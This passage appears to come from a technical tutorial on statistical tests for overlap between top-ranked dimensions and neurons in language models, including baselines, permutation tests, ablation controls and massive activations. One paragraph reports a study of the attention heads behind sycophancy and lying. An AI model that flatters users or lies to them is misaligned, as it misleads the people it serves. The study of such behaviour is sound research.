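$$E[X]=\sum_{j=1}^{d}q_j^2=\frac{K^2}{d}+d\operatorname{Var}(q),$$

where Var(q) is the variance of these probabilities across dimensions. Any inequality between dimensions raises the expected overlap. If 100 dimensions each have a 10% chance of making the top 20, and the other 3,996 share the remaining ten places equally, the expected overlap is 1.03. That is ten times the uniform figure, although no dimension is hot more than a tenth of the time.

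*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports high overlap between the neurons identified from ordinary text and those identified from the same text with the words shuffled. A natural baseline is the overlap between unrelated inputs in the same model, which can also be high.

### Subtracting each dimension's baseline

One remedy is to rank dimensions by how much hotter they are than usual:

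1. Score every dimension on the texts of interest.
2. Score it again on a separate, varied sample of texts.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.
4. Divide the difference by the dimension's standard deviation across texts.
5. Rank the results and keep the top K.

Suppose dimension P averages 515 on program code and 500 on other text, while dimension Q averages 12 and 3. P has the larger raw score and the larger difference, 15 against 9. But if P typically varies by 40 from text to text and Q by 2, the standardized differences are 0.4 for P and 4.5 for Q, so Q ranks first.

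In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate what six language models represent about a word from what they represent about its grammatical class. They divided by the standard deviation because a few very large dimensions would otherwise have dominated the result. To judge whether two components used the same directions, they compared the overlap with that of 200 random subspaces of equal rank.

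The baseline should not come from the lists being compared. With only two conditions, such as code and prose, subtracting each from the other gives scores that are equal in size and opposite in sign. The dimensions that rise for code are exactly those that fall for prose, so two short lists of the largest increases cannot overlap, whatever the data. If we rank by the size of the change and ignore its direction, the two lists are always identical.

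### Audio and text neurons

Lin and colleagues asked whether models that accept sound use the same neurons to represent "angry" in a voice and "angry" in a written description. They studied neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, but their design, which combines baseline subtraction with two different tests, is also a good one for comparing hot dimensions.

They used three models (Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3) and four tasks, with 500 recordings per task. The labels covered nine animal sounds, five emotions, two genders and eight spoken languages. For each label they wrote five short descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry." They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of an input and then over all inputs with the same label. If $\mu^m(c)$ is that average for label c, with m standing for audio or text, the score is

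$$s^m(c)=\mu^m(c)-\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\mu^m(c'),$$

where C is the set of labels. The team subtracted the baseline separately for audio and text, then compared the audio list for each label with the text list, so the scores were not mirror images of each other.

They chose K on a held-out 20% of the recordings, trying eight values from 25 to 4,000 and keeping the one with the highest average Jaccard index. They then selected the neurons again and measured the overlap using only the remaining recordings, which kept the choice of K from inflating the result.

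The first test was hypergeometric, with every p-value below 10⁻²⁹. To compare matching pairs of labels with mismatched ones in the second test, the team calculated the difference between the average Jaccard indices of the two groups, then repeated the calculation for every possible way of pairing the audio labels with the text labels. The p-value is the share of pairings, including the true one, with a difference at least as large. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni:

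| Task | Labels | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs | Uniform draw | Smallest possible p | Pairing p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 9 | 0.245 | 0.093 | 0.00019 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000028 |
| Emotion | 5 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.00010 | 0.0083 | 0.042 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.144 | 0.070 | 0.00019 | 0.5 | not testable |
| Language | 8 | 0.177 | 0.089 | 0.00010 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

For emotion, the Jaccard indices correspond to about 30 shared neurons out of 100 for matching pairs and 20 for mismatched ones. Uniform draws from the model's 530,432 neurons would share 0.02 on average. An overlap of 20 has a hypergeometric p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵, so a test against the uniform baseline would find a highly significant link even for a mismatched pair, such as angry voices and the word "happy". Only the ten or so additional neurons are evidence of a link between matching labels, and the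 appropriate p-value for that link is 0.042.

Subtracting the baseline evidently left some of the general overlap. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so neurons whose activity varies a lot could rank highly for several labels. Some labels may also share features.

The number of labels limits how small a p-value the second test can produce. Five labels allow 5! = 120 pairings, so p cannot be below 1/120. Two labels allow only two pairings, one of which is the true one, so p is at least 0.5 however strong the effect. In all three models, matching gender pairs shared 1.35 to 2.77 times as many neurons as mismatched pairs, but the team reported this only as a description.

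Lin and colleagues also tested whether the shared neurons simply reflected the label words or the layers they were in. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, they replaced "angry" with "furious" and the other labels with synonyms. At larger values of K, the new lists of shared neurons had a Jaccard index of about 0.52 with the original lists, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 between different labels. Between 48% and 73% of the shared emotion neurons were in the last quarter of the layers, so the team compared the effect of altering them with the effect of altering random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. The shared neurons' advantage barely changed. Layer location could not explain the overlap either, because restricting the draw to a quarter of the neurons would raise the expected overlap only from 0.02 to 0.08, far below the observed 20 or 30.

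### What to shuffle

The pairing test is a permutation test. It repeatedly rearranges something that should not matter under the null hypothesis and checks how unusual the real arrangement is. The baseline depends on what the researcher rearranges. Shuffling all the dimension numbers in one list reproduces the hypergeometric distribution, so it has the same problem.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) gives an example from attention heads in Gemma 4 31B. Four heads whose removal mattered ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st of 192 on a score for copying text. The hypergeometric probability that all four would be in the top 38 is 0.0013, and 10,000 random shuffles of the scores gave the same value. The p-value rose to 0.013 when each shuffle used the best result across three scores and three cut-offs, to account for the analyst's choice of both.

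A restricted shuffle preserves structure that could explain the overlap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the attention heads that matter most for sycophancy with those that matter most for lying. Since both sets might cluster in the same layers, it shuffled heads only within their own layer. Gemma-2-2B-IT has 208 heads, and the two top-15 lists shared 13 of them, compared with 1.1 expected from a uniform draw. Even if both lists were drawn at random from the same 48 heads, the expected overlap would be only 4.7. The restricted shuffle did not make the overlap lose significance in any of the eight models tested. It still treats heads within a layer as interchangeable, so it can't rule out that the overlap comes from heads that are important for almost every task.

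Shuffling the tasks' domain labels can rule out overlap caused by neurons that are important for every task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of many tasks and grouped the tasks into four cognitive domains. It then compared the average overlap within domains with the average across domains, and repeated this for 10,000 random assignments of tasks to domains. Neurons that are important for every task raise both averages equally, so they cannot create a difference between the two.

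The same test works for hot dimensions in a single model. Suppose we have 12 collections of text, four each on law, medicine and cooking:

1. Make a top-20 list for each collection.
2. Count the overlap for all 66 pairs of lists.
3. Subtract the average overlap between subjects from the average within subjects.
4. Reassign the 12 collections to three groups of four at random and recalculate the difference.
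5. Repeat step 4 many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

There are 5,775 ways to form the groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.00017. A collection on law and one on medicine can share 15 dimensions without affecting the result, as long as two collections on law also share 15.

When a test uses a random sample of rearrangements, its p-value should be

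$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1},$$

where m is the number of rearrangements and b is how many of them gave a result at least as large as the real one. The added ones stand for the real arrangement, which is as likely as any other under the null hypothesis. With 19 shuffles, a real result with nothing behind it will beat all of them 5% of the time. The plain proportion b/m would then be zero, while the corrected formula gives 0.05. With 10,000 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/10,001, which is why the study of sycophancy and lying reports p < 10⁻⁴ for every model. Lin and colleagues did not need to add anything, because they went through every possible pairing and the true one was already among them.

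The same precaution applies when reporting only the best of many dimensions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), by Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, scores each residual stream dimension by how well its sign separates a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A single dimension chosen in advance would score about 0.5 by chance. But the paper reports the best of thousands of dimensions, so the team also found the best dimension for each of 100 random sets of 50 tokens. The 95th percentile of these random scores was 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. The real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88, which is still well above chance, but by a considerably smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

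### Which dimensions could have made the list

Geneticists met these problems earlier. A typical experiment produces a list of genes whose activity differs between two conditions, such as diseased and healthy tissue. Researchers then test whether the list contains unusually many genes from some category, such as cell division. The calculation is the same as for the overlap between two top-K lists. *Enrichment or depletion of a GO category within a class of genes* (Rivals, Personnaz and colleagues, 2007) states the null hypothesis as a random choice from the total population of genes, such as the genes expressed in the experiment.

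The choice of population, which geneticists call the background set, can decide the result. In one of Rivals and colleagues' examples, there are 800 genes, of which 40 are on the list and 100 are in the category. Ten genes are in both, compared with five expected by chance, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. If we add 7,200 genes that the experiment could never have detected and that are not in the category, the overlap is still ten, but the expected number falls to 0.5 and the p-value falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

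Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, describe three reasons why a uniform draw from the whole genome can be the wrong baseline. A measuring device covers some kinds of gene better than others, it detects some genes less reliably, and each tissue uses only part of the genome. On one common gene chip, genes linked to acetylation were overrepresented with p < 7 × 10⁻⁵¹ before anyone had run an experiment. *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* gives the example of comparing brain tumours with healthy brain tissue. If the background is the whole genome, categories such as synaptic transmission look significant merely because both samples come from the brain.

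The problem persisted for years after geneticists identified it. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 186 articles and found that 95% of analyses of this type either lacked an appropriate background set or did not describe one.

For hot dimensions in one model, the whole hidden size is often too large a background. Suppose only 400 of 4,096 dimensions ever reach the top 20 on a large, separate sample of texts. Two lists of 20 drawn uniformly at random from those 400 would share one dimension on average, and the p-value for two shared dimensions would be 0.26 instead of 0.0041. Timmons and colleagues found that correcting the background tends to weaken or remove significant results, and the same would probably happen here.

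Restricting the background is less appropriate for two independently trained models. A dimension that never becomes hot in one model could have become hot with a different seed, so all 4,096 are real candidates. Removing dimensions that were unlikely to appear on either list would make a correct calculation wrong.

### Weighting the draw

The remaining 400 candidates are unlikely to have equal chances of being selected, so a better null hypothesis gives each dimension its own weight. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, did this for experiments that count RNA fragments. Long or very active genes produce more fragments, which makes real differences in them easier to detect. *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements* explains that the standard test would find some of the same categories even in randomized data. Young and colleagues therefore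 weighted each gene by its probability of being selected, which they estimated from its length or fragment count. With these weights, the category "nucleus" fell from 3rd place to 4,303rd in one data set, while "endoplasmic reticulum" stayed in 6th.

Wallenius's noncentral hypergeometric distribution is the weighted version of the hypergeometric distribution. It describes picking items one at a time, where each remaining item's chance of being picked next is proportional to its weight. For two groups of items, we need only the ratio of their weights. Suppose the 20 dimensions on list A are, on other texts, ten times as likely to be picked as the average dimension outside it. The expected overlap with another top-20 list is then about 0.92, and the p-value for two shared dimensions is about 0.23. In SciPy, `nchypergeom_wallenius.sf(1, 4096, 20, 20, 10)` computes this p-value.

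A single ratio hides differences within each group. With an individual weight for every dimension, simulation is easier:

1. On separate texts, record how often each dimension makes the top 20.
2. Use these frequencies as weights, with a small positive weight for dimensions that never appeared.
3. Draw 20 dimensions one at a time and count how many are on list A.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and calculate the p-value with the added ones.

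A simpler method, which needs no weights, is to make a top-20 list for each of several hundred unrelated texts and count how many dimensions each list shares with list A. If list B shares 17 and the unrelated lists typically share 15 or 16, we can see how unusual 17 is by counting how many unrelated lists share at least that many. These lists also preserve any tendency of dimensions to appear together, which independent weights leave out.

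### Dimensions that appear together

In LLaMA2-7B, dimensions 1415 and 2533 have their massive activations at the same tokens. A list that contains one is likely to contain the other, so matches tend to come in pairs. In an extreme case, the 4,096 dimensions would form 2,048 inseparable pairs, and each top-20 list would contain ten pairs chosen at random. The expected overlap would still be 0.098 dimensions, but the probability of sharing at least two would be 0.048, about 12 times the hypergeometric value, because each shared pair gives two matches.

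Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, measured the effect of such correlations by simulation. They generated data on 10,000 genes for two groups of ten people, with no real difference between the groups, and divided the genes into sets of 100. With independent genes, a hypergeometric test at the 0.1% level rejected 0.06% of the sets. With a correlation of 0.5 within each set, it rejected 4.9%, nearly 50 times the stated rate.

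Goeman and Bühlmann also object that the hypergeometric test treats genes as the random sample, so its p-value describes what would happen with new genes in the same people. Biologists usually want to know what would happen with new people. Applied to one language model, the test likewise gives a p-value about new dimensions when the question concerns new texts. Goeman and Bühlmann recommend permuting the people's group labels, which preserves the correlations between genes, and for hot dimensions we can permute the texts' group labels. Their published steps use the proportion of permutations with a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value can be zero. It would be better to add one to both the numerator and the denominator.

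The test remains valid for two independently initialized models even when dimensions within a model are correlated. The correlated pairs in one model are unrelated to how dimensions are numbered in the other, so all sets of K indices remain equally likely.

### Layers and tokens are not separate trials

Suppose two unrelated models share one top-20 dimension, and it stays hot in both through the same 20 of 32 layers. A binomial test that treats each layer as a separate trial, with a 9.35% chance of a match, gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. But the residual stream carries the same large values from layer to layer, so the 20 matches are a single coincidence with a probability of about one in eleven. Making one list of hot dimensions per model, instead of one per layer, avoids this error.

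When we compare two layers of one model, their lists of hot dimensions overlap mainly because the residual stream carries the earlier layer's values forward to the later one. To test whether both layers write to the same dimensions, we should rank dimensions by the update each layer adds instead of by the running total. Some dimensions may still receive large updates from nearly every layer, so we should also compare the overlap with that of other pairs of layers.

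Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, studied whether hidden states change before an attention sink appears, meaning an early token that draws much of the attention. Sinks tend to form at characteristic layers, so a method could seem to predict them from depth alone. To hold depth constant, Yang and Song compared only prompts in the same model and at the same layer. Information about the hidden states still raised the average precision of next-layer sink prediction from 0.857 to 0.913.

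They also kept all the data from one prompt together when they divided it for testing, and resampled whole prompts to calculate uncertainty. This matters because tokens from the same text resemble each other. If m tokens from each text have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall mean is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 64 texts of 512 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 26.6, so the 32,768 tokens carry about as much information as 1,230 independent ones. A massive activation that occurs only at the first token gives 64 observations, one per text.

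Shuffling individual tokens can make a difference between two groups of texts look significant when it isn't. Each shuffled group would contain some tokens from every text, so the groups' top-20 lists would be almost identical. An overlap of 14 between the real groups would then look surprisingly low, even if two random groups of whole texts usually share only 15. The test should shuffle whole texts instead, or whole documents if several texts come from the same one.

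### Using the same texts twice

Two lists can also overlap because they share sampling errors. If one odd text makes dimension 900 unusually hot, it may put that dimension on the lists for two layers, or for a model and its fine-tuned version. The overlap will then be higher than it would be on fresh texts.

The remedy is to divide the texts in two, make the first list from one half and the second from the other, then swap the halves and average the two overlaps. Houghton and colleagues used the same idea to measure how strongly a model represents a component of a word's meaning. If the true component is the vector v, and two separate samples give v + e₁ and v + e₂, then

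$$E[(v+e_1)\cdot(v+e_2)]=\|v\|^2,$$

provided that the errors are independent and average zero. Multiplying one estimate by itself would add the average of ‖e‖² and make pure noise look like a real component.

Independently initialized models can safely process the same texts, because the symmetry argument holds for any texts. Using the same texts is better for these models, since differences in subject matter then can't explain a low overlap.

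### Comparing whole rankings

Rank-rank hypergeometric overlap, which Plaisier and colleagues introduced for gene lists in 2010, removes the need to choose a single K. It moves a cut-off down each of two rankings and calculates a hypergeometric p-value for every pair of cut-offs. The resulting map shows whether the rankings agree at the top, at the bottom or throughout. With 4,096 dimensions and steps of 64, the map has 64 × 64 cells, although hot dimensions would need finer steps near the top.

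Rosenblatt and Stein, who wrote an R package for the method, warn that the original version's two-sided p-values do not control the false positive rate. The original used whichever tail of the distribution was relevant, while their package adds the probabilities from both tails.

The map removes the arbitrary cut-off, but every cell still uses the hypergeometric distribution, which assumes a uniform random draw. In a single model, most dimensions have a fairly steady scale across prompts, so the rankings for two prompts could agree from top to bottom and nearly every cell would be significant. Subtracting baselines first would make the map more informative. To get a p-value for the whole map, we can shuffle the text labels and compare the strongest cell in the real map with the strongest cell in each shuffled map.

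### Untrained networks and unrelated models

Some overlap might come from the architecture or the measuring code, without any contribution from training. To check, researchers can run the same procedure on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to break activations down into interpretable features. They compared trained Pythia models with four kinds of control:

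- the model's original weights before training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and output matrices left in place
- the trained model with random noise in place of its token embeddings

In many settings, standard quality scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones. For Pythia-6.9b, automatic explanations of the features scored similarly in both, while the scores with noise as input were close to chance. However, features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random networks did not become more complex with depth.

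For hot dimensions, the control that keeps the trained embeddings is especially useful. If two prompts also share many top-20 dimensions in that network, the embedding table alone may explain the overlap. The initial weights could also produce overlap, since Li and colleagues found that untrained transformers already favour certain dimensions. But random networks are a weak control for massive activations, which develop during training. A trained model can easily show more overlap than a random network because it has the same massive activations for every prompt.

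The most convincing control for a comparison between models is a group of trained models known to be unrelated. To test whether models A and B have a common origin, we can also compare A with several models of the same width trained from different seeds, using the same texts and code to find the hot dimensions in every model. If a shared position encoding or a program that breaks ties by index were causing the overlap, the unrelated models would overlap with A too. If B shares more dimensions with A than any of 19 unrelated models does, the p-value is 1/20. Getting below 0.01 would take at least 100 unrelated models, and most hidden sizes probably have far fewer, so in practice the control works best as a check on the hypergeometric calculation.

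## Whether shared dimensions do the same work

An overlap far above the level for unrelated models needs an explanation, but it is not yet evidence that the shared dimensions have the same function, because both lists rank dimensions only by size. A very large dimension can still have little effect if later weights there are close to zero or other dimensions cancel its contribution. Researchers find out what a dimension does by changing its value while the model is running and measuring how the output changes.

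### Setting values to zero or to their mean

In zero ablation, researchers set the chosen activations to zero. In mean ablation, they replace each one with its average over a sample of texts. They can also set all the other dimensions to zero, to see what the model can still do with only the chosen ones.

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results. If a dimension has a value of 4 at every token, zero ablation removes that value, but mean ablation changes nothing because the mean is also 4. A harmless mean ablation therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on how the dimension varies across tokens, though it may still depend on the dimension's mean.

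Zeroing can make a dimension look more important than it is. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues pointed out that activations are rarely zero, so zeroing can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from that. In LLaMA2-7B, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean of the largest massive activation. Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which inserts the value the model computes for a different input. Patching keeps the value realistic but, like mean ablation, changes almost nothing when the activation is nearly constant.

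### Why random sets should match on magnitude

The usual control is to ablate an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions. If that does as much damage, the chosen dimensions matter no more than the others. But most randomly chosen dimensions have activations of ordinary size, so removing them changes the residual stream far less. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B have a combined length of about 3,180, while four values at the median of 0.2 have a combined length of 0.4. Removing the massive activations is therefore a change about 8,000 times larger, so it's not very surprising if it does more damage.

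The same problem affects searches for specialized neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected neurons that responded differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, and found that zeroing them harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues object that this selection tends to pick up outliers because their activations are large. The damage could then come from removing outliers rather than disabling a language network.

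A better control matches the random set to the chosen one. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) did this for 26 features that seemed to help a model correct itself. It compared them with three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Only removing the original set reduced self-correction.

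No other dimensions are as hot as the hottest ones, so an exactly matched control is impossible. One alternative is to push the hidden state equally far in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used this control for a direction that switches a Qwen model from English to Chinese. Pushing along that direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length, so the size of the push can't explain the switch.

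A random push is still an imperfect control for zeroing because of normalization. Suppose a token's massive activations have a combined length of 3,000 and its other coordinates have a combined length of 150. Zeroing the massive activations makes the vector about 20 times shorter, so RMSNorm makes each remaining coordinate about 20 times larger. A random push of length 3,000 makes the vector longer. Swapping the massive values with those of randomly chosen dimensions would preserve the vector's length. If zeroing and swapping do similar damage, the loss of length is probably not the main cause of the damage from zeroing.

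### Four values that act as constants

In the best-known ablation of massive activations, Sun and colleagues (2024) changed the activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Setting four activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing.

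Replacing the same four values with their means left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these values but doesn't need them to vary from text to text. They act as constants, much like the learned biases in many networks. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of values near the median, which did not hurt performance. These values were not matched on magnitude, but the evidence that the original four act as constants comes from the mean ablation and doesn't depend on this control.

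The result for LLaMA2-7B does not hold for every model with massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the experiment on many more models, this time with a beginning-of-sequence token. These are some of the WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
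| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

All seven models have massive activations by the same definition. Zeroing these activations ruins LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B but makes no measurable difference to OPT-6.7B. Within the Gemma 3 family, it badly degrades one model and hardly changes a larger one. The study found no reliable way to predict which models depend on their massive activations. The damage tended to be worse in models whose massive activations rose and fell abruptly and stayed flat in between, but Gemma-7B was an exception.

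### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

Macocco and colleagues tested the outlier dimensions they had found in the last layer of eight models. The table gives next-word prediction accuracy, in percent, for six of these models.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Unchanged | Outliers set to zero | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
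| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |

The team repeated the random controls with ten seeds. Zeroing an equal number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and keeping only random dimensions left accuracy below 0.1%.

In pythia-12b, the outlier dimensions push the model toward predicting common words. The full model predicted 7,504 different tokens over 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Without the outliers it predicted 11,116, and with only the outliers it predicted 195, with "the" predicted in 15,272 cases. Always predicting common words is crude, but "the" and "a" alone are correct 7.5% of the time. For these common words, the 36 outliers contributed about as much to the model's score as the other 5,084 dimensions together.

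The same rule found dimensions with different roles in other models. In opt-13b, the outliers' contributions to the score cancel almost exactly, which would explain why removing them has little effect. In stable-12b, removing the outliers reduced the number of different predictions from 8,029 to 1,821, the opposite of what happened in pythia-12b.

The random dimensions were not matched on magnitude, so some of the accuracy lost in pythia-12b could come from general disruption. But magnitude alone is a poor explanation, because opt-13b has the most extreme outliers of any model in the study and lost only 0.2 points without them.

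### Massive activations and attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, tokens that receive most of the attention in many heads. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 across the tokens it can see, even when none of them is useful. By attending to a sink, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because the sink's value vector, the information the head would copy from it, is close to zero. Researchers disagree about whether massive activations exist to create sinks or have a function of their own.

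The evidence for a single mechanism comes mainly from interventions on trained models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) stopped massive activations from forming in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's output at the first token. The share of heads that gave that token at least 30% of their attention on average fell from 85–100% to zero. The intervention also stopped the hidden states from collapsing towards a single direction in the middle layers. The team proved that this collapse must happen when one token's vector is much longer than the rest.

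However, the intervention removed the block's whole output at that token, so the sinks may have depended on something besides the massive values. Mao and colleagues made a narrower change in LLaMA-3.2-1B, altering one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. The massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average share of attention in the next block fell from 89% to about 46%, which is still a lot for one token.

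The evidence for two functions comes mostly from training new models. In 2026, Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
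| Element-wise function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| A learned gate for each attention channel | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5% |
| Training only on predictions with long contexts | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

The second and third rows have many sinks without the usual massive activations. The last row has far larger massive activations but few sinks. None of these changes made the model worse at predicting text, so neither phenomenon seems necessary for the other or for good performance.

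These results are compatible with those from finished models. A trained model's attention heads have learned to recognize the sink by its massive activation, so removing the activation disables them. If training never produces the activation, the heads can learn another way to find the first token. McClendon and colleagues cite another experiment, in which weakening the gradients through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. That experiment was based on the idea that sinks may cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. Sinks collect gradients from many later tokens, and a massive activation may develop because normalization then makes those gradients smaller.

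*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens. In support of this, sinks returned in a model without massive activations once the researchers removed the sink's value vector.

Qiu and colleagues think attention sinks and dimensions that are large at most tokens work on the same principle. Both put a large number into a normalization step, which makes the other values smaller. For example, if 4,095 dimensions have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 200, RMSNorm divides them all by about 3.3, which shrinks the ordinary values to 0.3. The hot dimension becomes 61, but a learned gain of 0.006 then reduces it to 0.37, so it adds little itself even though it controls the scale of the others.

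Experiments support this account. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 during training, the model failed to learn. When they gave a model learned gates that could do the rescaling directly, its largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and its loss improved slightly. Rescaling could still serve two functions, because rescaling a head's output and rescaling a token's vector affect different computations.

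*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* argues that massive activations also make a model harder to fool with small changes to its input, by keeping its internal values far from the points where neurons switch on or off. Zeroing the top six activations in Pythia 160M cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 6.1%. But zeroing the top six also cut ordinary accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, and a model damaged this much could be easier to fool for many reasons.

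The training experiments are the stronger evidence, and they suggest that attention sinks and massive activations serve separate functions that the standard recipe happens to link. If so, two models could both have attention sinks when only one has massive activations, and comparing their hot dimensions would miss the sinks they share.

### When overlap and function come apart

Hanna and colleagues' 2025 comparison of circuits measured function as well as overlap. Its five tasks on grammar and word meaning count as formal, and the other five as functional. Each circuit was large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task. The team then ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated its cross-task faithfulness,

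$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ is the performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the performance with everything disrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the full model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another (median Jaccard index 0.15) than with the circuits for functional tasks (0.11). Faithfulness separated the two groups more clearly. When a circuit ran another task from its own group, median faithfulness was 0.11 for formal tasks and 0.14 for functional ones, but it was only 0.01 and 0.05 when the task came from the other group. The separation was clearer still for circuits built from whole components or single neurons. A median of 0.11 is low, so the formal circuits are far from interchangeable,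 but they partly work on each other's tasks despite sharing few edges.

A circuit can also overlap heavily with a known one and still fail completely. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared automatically found circuits with one that researchers had found by hand, for a task in which GPT-2 must name the person receiving an object. The smallest automatic circuit with at least 90% of the known circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. For a task about comparing years, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. This is probably because components work in sequence, so one missing connection can stop the rest from having any effect.

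### Overlap as a first screen

Overlap is still useful because measuring it takes little compute. Ranking the dimensions of eight models takes one pass over the texts per model, and the eight lists are enough to compare all 28 pairs. Ablating each model's top 20 dimensions one at a time, with ten control sets for each, would take 8 × 20 × 11 = 1,760 passes. If two models have a common ancestor, their shared hot dimensions are a sensible place to start, since the newer model probably inherited both the dimensions and the weights that read them.

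Index overlap is a poor way to find dimensions with the same function in unrelated models, because it would miss nearly all those with different indices. Matching dimensions by their activations finds more of the right candidates, although it can also pair dimensions that respond to the same tokens but have different effects. For example, the first-token spikes in LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-6.7B could look very similar, but only LLaMA-2-7B depends on its massive activations.

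Even for related models, a shared index is only a reason to check whether the dimension has the same function in both, because further training can change the weights that read from it without changing its magnitude.

### A test for a shared role

To show that a dimension has the same role in two models, a study could proceed as follows:

1. **Pair the dimensions.** Use the index if the models are related, and activations on the same texts if they are not.
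2. **Predict the effect.** State what the dimension does, which behaviour should change without it, and which should stay the same. If it favours common words, zeroing it should make "the" less likely but should not affect the choice between "is" and "are".
3. **Ablate it in both models.** Use new texts, try both zero and mean ablation, and compare the effects with those of at least 99 control interventions matched on magnitude.
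4. **Compare the pattern of damage.** Record how much each ablation changes the loss at every token. The patterns for paired dimensions should be more alike than those for other pairs of hot dimensions in the two models.
5. **Exchange the values.** In model B, replace the dimension's value with the one model A computes at the same token, after using separate texts to adjust for differences in sign and scale.

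*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) offers a template for the second and third steps. It removed features that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. It required this to affect those sentences more than removing equal-sized random sets of features did, and to affect grammatical sentences by no more than a small threshold. The threshold matters because a non-significant difference alone could just mean that the study had too little data.

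The fourth step controls for the effect that ablating any hot dimension might have. The pairing test used for audio and text neurons would also suit this comparison.

The fifth step can use the faithfulness formula with the mean-ablated model as the baseline. Suppose model B's accuracy falls from 45% to 41% when the dimension is fixed at its mean. If inserting model A's values brings it back to 44%, they recover (44 − 41)/(45 − 41) = 75% of the loss. Values from a different hot dimension in model A should recover almost none of it. This step can't test massive activations that act as constants, because fixing them at their means does no damage. Evidence for those has to come from specific effects, such as whether attention to the first token disappears in both models.

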